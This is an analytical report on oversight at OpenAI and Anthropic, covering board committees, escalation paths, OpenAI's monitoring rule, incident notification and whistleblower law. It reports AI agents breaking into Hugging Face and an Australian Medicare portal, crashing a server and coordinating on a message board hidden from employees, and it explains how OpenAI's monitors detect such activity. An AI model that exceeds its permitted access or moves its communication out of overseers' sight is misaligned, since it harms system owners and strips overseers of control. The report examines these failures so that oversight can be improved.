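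The Foundation can also act on a single model through its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's own board. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". If OpenAI's staff found that a model was below every capability threshold, and the chief executive approved it, the committee could still block its release. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

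Two parts of the memorandum suggest different versions of this power. Under one, the committee will have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, to be set out in a contract between the nonprofit and the company. If that means a model must wait for the committee's consent, the committee has a veto, and any delay on its part holds up the release. The other gives the committee authority to halt releases, which could mean that a model goes ahead unless the committee notices a problem and acts in time. The contract would settle this, but OpenAI has not published it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates that criticised the restructuring, the company has also not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security".

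The memorandum is also much clearer about releases than about training. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", but the text mentions halting only releases. In the Hugging Face incident, the damage happened during testing, when there was no release to halt.

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This unusual duty should help the committee. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. An Anthropic director unsure whether to stop a model could therefore legitimately consider the cost to investors, while an OpenAI director would have to ignore it, although it is hard to prove that someone has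 done so.

### Why an agreement with a state is different

OpenAI had already written in February 2025 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025). The memorandum changed how easily OpenAI could take that power away.

The memorandum ends only if both OpenAI and the Attorney General consent in writing, whereas a company can generally amend its own policy by following its own procedure. A court in San Francisco resolves disputes about the memorandum. OpenAI must notify the Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority, and give at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change that would weaken its right to appoint directors. The state may hire experts to examine some of these changes at the nonprofit's expense.

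Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, secured similar commitments. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, so an official outside the company has a legal reason to object if it abandons its purpose.

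The protection has gaps. OpenAI has to notify California of a change to the committee's authority, but the clause does not explicitly require California's approval. The state could still argue that removing that authority would break the agreement, since OpenAI promised that the committee would "continue to have" it, but its attorney general would have to be willing to fight one of California's most valuable companies. The state also has no part in individual release decisions and may never learn that the committee stayed silent about a dangerous model. One person interviewed by Fortune thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the deal if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

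Even so, OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage over Anthropic's. OpenAI would at least have to tell a public official before abolishing its committee's power to halt a release, whereas Anthropic can change its safety framework without asking any government, and did so repeatedly in 2026.

### Directors who sit on both boards

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company. To block a release they had approved as company directors, they would have to overrule themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

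The agreements with the states include measures meant to offset the overlap between the boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors, so he can follow the company's plans without being responsible for its profits. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that a second director served only on the nonprofit's board.

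In July 2026, OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In September, the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board. He observes the company's board but has no vote on it. His appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director, although California's text refers to a "current" director and Christiano joined almost a year after the signing. The requirement was meant to add an independent person, and an experienced safety researcher is probably a better choice than a sitting director who resigned from the other board.

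Kolter and Christiano still cannot outvote the directors who serve on both boards. The committee also needs people to read test results and question engineers, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in a lawsuit in May that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may be less revealing than it sounds. But if the committee relies on the company's employees for its analysis, it has the same problem Caputo described in 2024.

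### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit business, and the board needed no one else's approval to dismiss him. Employees revolted and investors applied intense pressure. Four days later Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

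Stokel-Walker writes that an independent review later put the dismissal down to the directors' loss of trust in Altman, not to worries about safety. The directors were not trying to halt a model, so the episode is not direct evidence of what happens when a board tries to.

The distinction between trust and safety may be less sharp than the review's finding suggests. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer claimed Altman had launched the model GPT-4 Turbo before anyone had checked its safety, and had wrongly assured others that it needed no check. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had removed Altman, also testified that he had been dishonest about that launch. These accusations come from an opposing party and a former director, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI. Musk plans to appeal.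 But if a board cannot believe what its chief executive tells it about safety reviews, it cannot oversee safety, even if it has no concerns about a particular model.

The episode does show that a board can have full legal authority and still lose. The directors' vote was valid and took effect immediately, but for the decision to last, they needed employees to keep working under a new chief executive and investors to keep supporting the company, and they could not force either group to do so. Their brief public explanation also gave staff little reason to take their side.

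OpenAI's committee would be better placed today if it only wanted to delay a model. It can order a delay without dismissing anyone, and employees are less likely to revolt over a month's delay than over the loss of a popular chief executive. If the Foundation tried to remove Altman again, it would face much the same pressure. The memorandum protects the committee's powers, but it does not guarantee that members who use them would keep their seats. The board's membership changed after it dismissed Altman in 2023.

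Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so angry executives could not simply appoint friendlier ones, and the public shareholders would have too few votes to intervene. But the trust's main power is to replace directors, and a new board might then have to remove the chief executive, which is the kind of confrontation that OpenAI's directors lost. If Mowshowitz is right about the voting rules, founders and employees acting together could also legally overrule the trust, a power that OpenAI's staff did not have when they prevailed in 2023.

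### Recorded uses

The best evidence that either company's overseers have slowed a model is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript. He said that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions it had held a model back by requesting more data before a final review. He also said that nobody had objected when the committee used its authority.

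This sworn testimony suggests that the committee does more than receive reports. But it came from the committee's own chair, in a case where OpenAI benefited from showing that its nonprofit had real control. In the quoted answers, Kolter does not identify the models, the length of the delays or the dangers involved. He could be describing a week's delay to finish paperwork or a serious disagreement about biological weapons. The lack of pushback might mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

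The committee's role in the events before the Hugging Face break-in is unknown. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company made repairs and resumed its evaluations three days later. OpenAI has announced that the committee will oversee the investigation. It has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, and the committee's authority to halt a release was of little use if nobody did.

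Anthropic's trust has used its power to appoint directors, choosing Narasimhan in April 2026, but there is no public case of it removing a director, stopping a model or doing anything equivalent to Kolter's two delays. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, criticizes Anthropic for not showing that the trust could do anything its stockholders dislike.

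Anthropic's defenders can reply that the trust's power may influence executives even if the trustees never use it. Executives who know that the trust chooses most of the board have a reason to avoid decisions the trustees would hate, and outsiders would never see the launches they dropped. Part of the essay's complaint also no longer applies since the listing, because people who now buy Anthropic's shares on the market know that they cannot outvote the founders or choose most of the directors.

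This reply is reasonable, but it could also be made if the trust were weak, since executives could either respect or ignore a trust for years without a public dispute. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped select the original trustees. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the trust agreement, which would show who can end the trust and how many votes they need. It could also require executives to bring any release that the safety staff oppose to the trust-elected directors before launch.

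## How a safety warning reaches someone who can act

An engineer, an evaluator or an automatic monitor usually detects a problem first but has little authority to act on it. The escalation path has to carry the warning to someone with that authority, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, or Anthropic's executives, who can call off a training run.

### The parts of an escalation path

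A complete escalation path has eight parts. Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, is testing an unreleased model overnight, and a monitor detects the model trying passwords on a computer outside the test network.

| Part | At Tarn | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any attempt to log in to an outside computer | Each engineer decides what is worth reporting, and a tired one decides it can wait |
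| First recipient | The security engineer on duty | The alert goes to a shared channel, where everyone assumes that someone else is handling it |
| Severity grade | Red, the highest of three grades | The alert waits in the same queue as a full disk |
| Deadline | 20 minutes | The engineer investigates until she is certain, which takes a week |
| Default action | The test stops | The test continues because nobody has decided anything |
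| Next recipient | The head of security, then the chief executive | The warning gets no further than an engineer who is asleep |
| Written record | A log of the alert, the decision and the reasons | Nobody notices that this is the fourth such alert in a month |
| Closure | The head of security approves the repair, and the owner of the outside computer confirms that she knows | The test restarts with the same fault, or the victim never finds out |

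A deadline without a default action only lets people know when they are late. The escalation path is also useless if nothing triggers it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face break-in, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about. OpenAI had been monitoring only the work it considered riskiest. A shorter deadline or a more senior recipient would not have helped, because there was no alert about the message board to send.

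The work needed to close a warning varies widely. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report in late August, with the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser and METR and Redwood Research as outside investigators, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The report includes steps to prevent a repeat. If a monitor had only misread a harmless command, two lines in a log would be enough.

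### Chains of command, incident reports and complaints

A warning sent up the chain of command gets through only if every manager along the way passes it on, and one of them may want to protect a launch. An escalation path can let staff bypass those managers. Tarn's engineer, for example, can call the head of security directly, even if her own manager thinks the alert is trivial.

An incident report to a government, by contrast, is meant to inform officials, who usually cannot stop a training run that night. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). A company could let a dangerous test run for two weeks and still meet the 15-day deadline.

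A staff complaint usually concerns somebody's conduct, such as a manager ignoring a warning, and the person who makes it may need protection from retaliation. Raising an alert should be routine and involve no accusation, because engineers would report fewer strange test results if each report meant accusing a colleague.

Companies can make an escalation path "transparent" to staff, the board or the public. Making sure all staff know the path matters most to whoever is on duty overnight. The board can see how the path is working through, for instance, a monthly list of alerts, missed deadlines and pauses. Publishing the path lets outsiders compare what the company does with what it promised. A company can easily publish a path that its engineers have never read, or teach it to every engineer while directors remain unaware that staff dismissed forty alerts last month. Publishing exactly what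 the monitors look for would help people get around them, but deadlines, recipients and default actions are much less sensitive.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI published an escalation rule for its own training and testing. Small detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automatic investigators. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

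OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging an activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it gives the alert the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Suppose the monitoring system detects a break-in at 2:00. The alert should go out by 2:30, and the teams should pause the run by 3:00, assuming that their half hour begins when the system pages them. The total is about an hour, though it could be less because 30 minutes is the maximum for an alert. It could also be more, because these limits exclude the time before the system detects the break-in and the time it takes to shut the run down.

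An hour is quick for a decision that involves three teams, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time. A pause an hour after detection might have come too late to prevent any of it, though it would have stopped the agent from moving on to another target. Prevention therefore depends more on the other controls OpenAI announced that day, such as stronger sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. The pause also has to work when someone orders it, which OpenAI's kill switch did not do in September.

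The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the monitoring covers all tool use. Before the summer, the company had concentrated on frontier reinforcement learning runs and on frontier models its own employees were using, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights during training. The increase for a whole training run is smaller because part of the run's compute goes to updating the model. If inference made up half of a run's compute, monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

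### Pausing by default

Without a default action, the person who wants to stop a run has to show that something is wrong and persuade colleagues to leave expensive computers idle because of evidence that is half an hour old. If the evidence is unclear, the run continues. Under OpenAI's rule, the run is paused in unclear cases, which shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue and gives them a good reason to find out quickly what the model was doing.

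Pausing on an alarm will sometimes stop harmless work. A pause is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm the pause would prevent, is greater than the cost of pausing. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face hack. If an unnecessary pause cost $50,000, an invented figure, avoiding one such investigation would pay for between 80 and 300 of them, without counting any harm to Hugging Face. The teams should therefore pause even if they think an alarm has only a 2% chance of being real.

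The main danger of false alarms is probably that engineers woken every night for nothing will start to dismiss alerts without much thought. They have only half an hour to consider each one. How well the rule works therefore depends a good deal on the false alarm rate, which OpenAI did not give when it announced the rule. Someone outside the three teams could also check a sample of the alerts those teams dismissed.

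The wording of OpenAI's August rule leaves some difficult cases open, such as an accurate alert that seems harmless to the people who receive it. Under that rule, the responders who let OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation continue in late June might have called the alert a false positive, because they thought they knew the explanation. The rule would be safer if staff could clear an alert only by showing that the model had permission for what it did, not just by identifying which test the alert came from.

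It is also unclear who gives the order to pause. OpenAI expects "those teams" to do it, which could mean that any one of them may act or that all three must agree. The requirement for a conclusive finding suggests that disagreement should lead to a pause, but a researcher who is sure the alarm is false may not read it that way. And if nobody answers the page, nobody will carry out the default action. Tarn could avoid this by having software stop the test at the deadline unless somebody intervenes.

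The published rule also covers only the steps up to the pause: a trigger, first recipients, a severity grade, a deadline and a default action. OpenAI's announcement did not cover whom the teams must tell next, what they must record, or who may restart the run. Lower-priority alerts have no published deadline for a human response. OpenAI may have internal rules on all of this, some of which may be in its wider incident plan.

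### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI summarises that plan, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The plan covers many kinds of safety incident, including those the company must report by law, and a separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents. A warning can come from automatic monitoring, an employee, a customer, a regulator or the press. Under the plan, staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, assess its severity and notify the appropriate internal teams.

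Response teams then contain the incident and investigate its cause, scope and effects. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term repairs and may write a retrospective if it sees a need. The company also considers whether it has a legal duty to report the incident and whether it should contact anyone else.

This plan is broader than the 30-minute rule. It can handle employee concerns and outside complaints as well as monitor alarms, and it continues through to repair. But the summary is much less specific. It gives no internal deadlines, severity scale or default action, and it does not identify the "appropriate internal teams". OpenAI promises to take material changes in the framework to the Safety and Security Committee, but makes no similar promise about incidents.

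The summary sets no deadlines for telling outsiders except legal ones. If OpenAI must report an incident, it will gather information from the investigation and repair work and send it to the authorities on time. If it has no such duty, it considers whether contacting anyone is "advisable". That leaves staff free to finish investigating before they tell the victim, as they chose to do three months after OpenAI announced the framework in May.

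### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. After failing to get into restricted data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system run by the agency Services Australia. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted by Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model gained non-public access, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

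Some researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the site directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have just followed the site's own code. OpenAI later published a fuller account that described the access as unauthorised. The doubts affect how much blame the agent's conduct deserves, but they don't weaken the case for telling Services Australia quickly, because a portal that let in anyone who followed its code needed repair at least as urgently as one that had been hacked.

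The best record of who knew what comes from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the dates. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (late morning on 18 June in San Francisco). OpenAI began reviewing its earlier runs after the Hugging Face incident in July, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach internally. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

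| Period | Length | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI has not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team knows, and Services Australia does not |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning moves through the Australian government |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had documented the breach. The agent had entered a government system in the middle of a San Francisco working day, yet either no monitor raised an alarm or nobody acted on one. The August rule addresses this part of the delay. If the rule had applied to this model and the detectors had recognised the break-in, three teams would have known that afternoon.

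The rule would not have shortened the next 29 days, because it has no step for telling a system's owner that a model has entered it. OpenAI published the rule on 18 August, at least six days after its security team had documented the Medicare breach and 23 days before the company told Services Australia. OpenAI had no effective deadline for warning a victim that week, although it had a half-hour deadline for pausing a run.

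According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it waited so that it could finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its reason for waiting has some merit, because early findings are often wrong and the company was checking billions of old runs, so it could have alarmed many organisations over nothing.

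But the wait did not produce an accurate account. OpenAI wrote in its 10 September email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An August email with the same mistake would have been just as easy to correct, and Services Australia could have started fixing the flaw four weeks earlier. During those weeks, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

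OpenAI also told the four affected Australian agencies at different times, although its review had identified the activity at all of them by mid-August. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company contacted Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The institute had the least to worry about, since the agents had failed to bypass its access controls and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. Telling it last may have been a sensible use of severity grades, but a low grade does not seem to justify a wait of about six weeks.

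It is not publicly known who at OpenAI, apart from the security team, heard about the breach in August, or who decided to wait. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that Sam Altman met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September and, according to Marles, did not mention it. Altman may not have known about the breach. That would be a failure of escalation inside OpenAI, because the warning had not reached the chief executive several weeks after his security team wrote it down. If he did know, the warning had reached him and the delay was a decision rather than a failure of escalation. A written record of who received the warning and when would show which of these happened.

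Australia was responsible for most of the delay in the final nine days. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. OpenAI contributed to the delay by choosing that inbox first. Its email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", so someone sorting through public tips could easily miss that the company was admitting its own model had already entered the system. The delay would probably have been shorter if OpenAI had telephoned the national cyber security agency, or if a rule had required it to try someone else when nobody confirmed receipt within a day.

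### A default for telling the victim

OpenAI will now notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also supported making such reports mandatory.

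The company appears to be acting on this. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records and had notified over 100 organisations. When a model's activity exposes a possible vulnerability, the company now errs on the side of notifying, even if unsure whether the information was meant to be public. Whoever wants to stay silent therefore bears the burden of proof, as does anyone who wants to continue a run under the August rule.

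The word "immediately" sets no deadline and leaves open when the clock starts. The security team might start it when a monitor first flags a break-in, while a lawyer might prefer to wait until the company has confirmed one. A firmer rule could require the security team to contact the owner of an affected system within 24 hours of finding probable unauthorised access. The team would send the warning with whatever it knew by then, unless a named executive wrote down a reason to hold it back. It would close the case only after the owner had confirmed receipt.

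Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, but would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had. That is a much better standard than 29 days. But Orr was describing what Anthropic would have done, two weeks after OpenAI's delay had become a national scandal, and OpenAI's executives might well have given a similar answer in May.

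## Reporting a concern when the normal route fails

An escalation path fails when one of the people on it is the problem. At Tarn, the invented developer, the most serious alerts go to the head of security, who also decides when a test may restart. Suppose he has been closing these alerts unread to keep a launch on schedule. If an engineer notices and follows the procedure, her warning will go to him. Her own manager may also want to avoid a delay, so she needs a second route that bypasses both of them.

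She could report the problem to someone in the company but outside her chain of command, such as a director. That person could order a halt the same day but may not want to embarrass the company. She could also go to a regulator, which has less reason to protect the launch but may need months to understand the problem and may lack the power to intervene. Or she could tell the public, usually through a journalist. Publicity can move executives to act when everything else has failed, but it can't be undone and may reveal details that help attackers.

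California's AI law protects certain employees from dismissal or other punishment when they report concerns inside the company or to the authorities, but not when they talk to a journalist. Whether they can safely do that depends largely on other laws and on their contract, and in early 2024 OpenAI's contracts left departing staff very little freedom to do so.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

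In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

The agreements may also have obstructed reports to regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing the Washington Post, describes a letter that whistleblowers sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and required them to waive their right to whistleblower rewards, in violation of federal law.

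In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

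OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* dates the company's Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports around the clock, to April 2024, two months before the letter. Employees could therefore report a danger anonymously, but if the company ignored them, they might have had to give up their shares to tell anyone else after they left. A company has more reason to take an internal report seriously if the person who made it is free to take the concern elsewhere.

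### Anthropic's reporting policy

Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) had listed it as private. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, described the procedure in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and the policy seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations use it too. Anthropic gave its staff a revised version in February 2026 and posted it publicly in March. The revision added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

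Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a person reporting a concern can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. The policy requires Anthropic to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and keep a record of the report and its findings. Every quarter, Anthropic must update the Board on reports of possible breaches, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the Board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

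Including unsubstantiated reports in the quarterly update is sensible, because executives could otherwise keep a complaint from the directors by deciding it had no merit. But they can still delay it. Unless the company itself concludes that the breach is real and serious, a complaint that arrives just after one update might not reach the Board for three months, which is too late if it concerns a launch the following week.

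Anthropic has improved the route for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when the policy came out. Under the December 2025 text, these complaints went to Anthropic's President. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, required at least one recipient to be a Board member, and version 3.4 keeps that rule.

The change matters because the officer and the chief executive approve Risk Reports together. If a scientist complains that the officer ignored evidence of danger, the chief executive has probably approved the same decision. Under the old rule, another senior executive received the complaint and would have had to challenge one or both of these colleagues, whereas the Board has authority over all of them.

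Two weaknesses remain. The policy does not require the Board member to come from outside management, so a complaint could go to a director who is also an executive. The rule also covers only complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a complaint about the chief executive need not go to a director until the quarterly update. Anthropic could fix both by sending complaints about any senior executive to a director the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected.

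A more serious limitation is that the published procedure covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. A researcher who thinks a new model is too dangerous to use has no breach to report if the company wrote every report and obtained every approval that its policy requires. This has become more likely since Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, because continuing despite unacceptable risks might once have been a breach and may now be allowed.

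She could still comment on the draft Risk Report. Anthropic must share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version, but they now get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change to protect highly sensitive information as the company grows. That is a fair reason, but fewer people can now notice a misleading omission.

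Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation if they report breaches. It also promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must leave them free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

These terms would have prevented the choice Kokotajlo faced. However, the promise does not mention confidentiality, which is a separate obligation. A former employee could call Anthropic reckless in a newspaper but might still break her contract if she published the test results that would prove it.

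### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its own policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements (OpenAI, 2024). The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's Attorney General. In January 2026, AIWI judged a revised version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

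The version OpenAI now publishes treats AI safety concerns as a separate category from misconduct, with its own procedure. At OpenAI, the researcher who thinks a properly approved model is dangerous could therefore report her concern without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. This is an advantage over Anthropic's published procedure.

Before OpenAI revised the 2024 version of its policy, AIWI and a group of experts evaluated it and sent their findings to the company's leadership. Outsiders can evaluate a policy only if they can read it. As of December 2025, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published theirs only in fragments or not at all, according to AIWI. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can therefore compare its protections for staff, which may be excellent, with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

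### What California's law protects

A company can rewrite its own policy, so employees are safer if the law protects them as well. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains the main protections written specifically for people at frontier developers. These protections depend on who is reporting and what they report.

The strongest protections are for "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Someone who tests models for help with biological weapons is almost certainly covered, while a salesperson who overhears a worrying conversation probably is not. Many people fall in between. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in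 SB 53* suggests that most staff whose work relates to AI safety are likely to qualify, but that courts may have to decide.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. The danger must result from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also take one of a few forms, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this threshold will deter people from reporting, because the harm from a new AI risk is hard to estimate. It notes that New York protects reports of significant danger to even one person.

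Employees are also protected when they report violations of SB 53 itself. This protection is much broader, because California's general whistleblower law already covers any employee who reports illegal conduct. If a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) breaks the law by ignoring its own safety framework, an employee in any department can report it to the Attorney General without estimating how many people might die.

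Only some staff can safely report a danger that breaks no law. A critic quoted by the San Francisco Public Press complained that the statute had been narrowed to certain staff and to threats of catastrophic property damage. The statute also covers deaths and injuries, and it leaves the broader protection for reporting violations intact.

Tarn's engineer probably counts as a covered employee, since responding to alerts is her job. She might struggle to show that a model trying passwords on one outside computer could cause $1 billion in damage. But if Tarn is a large developer and has promised in its framework to investigate every serious alert, the head of security is breaking that promise by closing alerts unread, and the engineer can report the violation.

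She would not have this protection if she were a contractor. Amendments to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This is a large gap because AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must update the employee on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The monthly update is a useful addition to what Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, because an employee who learns that nothing is happening can go to the Attorney General.

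If the report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the statute does not forbid sharing it, and a careless employer still could. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation covers her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who was sincere but had weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law if the company dismissed her.

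An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. The higher standard is valuable to employees because employers can nearly always offer another reason. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 might not have helped her anyway, because the danger she described would probably not have met the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

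The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with billions in revenue. A lawsuit is probably the stronger deterrent, since a court can award damages and legal fees and block the whistleblower's dismissal while the case continues.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. A covered employee might therefore report a dangerous but legal training run and keep her job, but the run could still continue.

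### Proposals in Congress

No single federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies, and most existing protections apply only to particular kinds of wrongdoing. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly identical protections and also cover contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August 2026.

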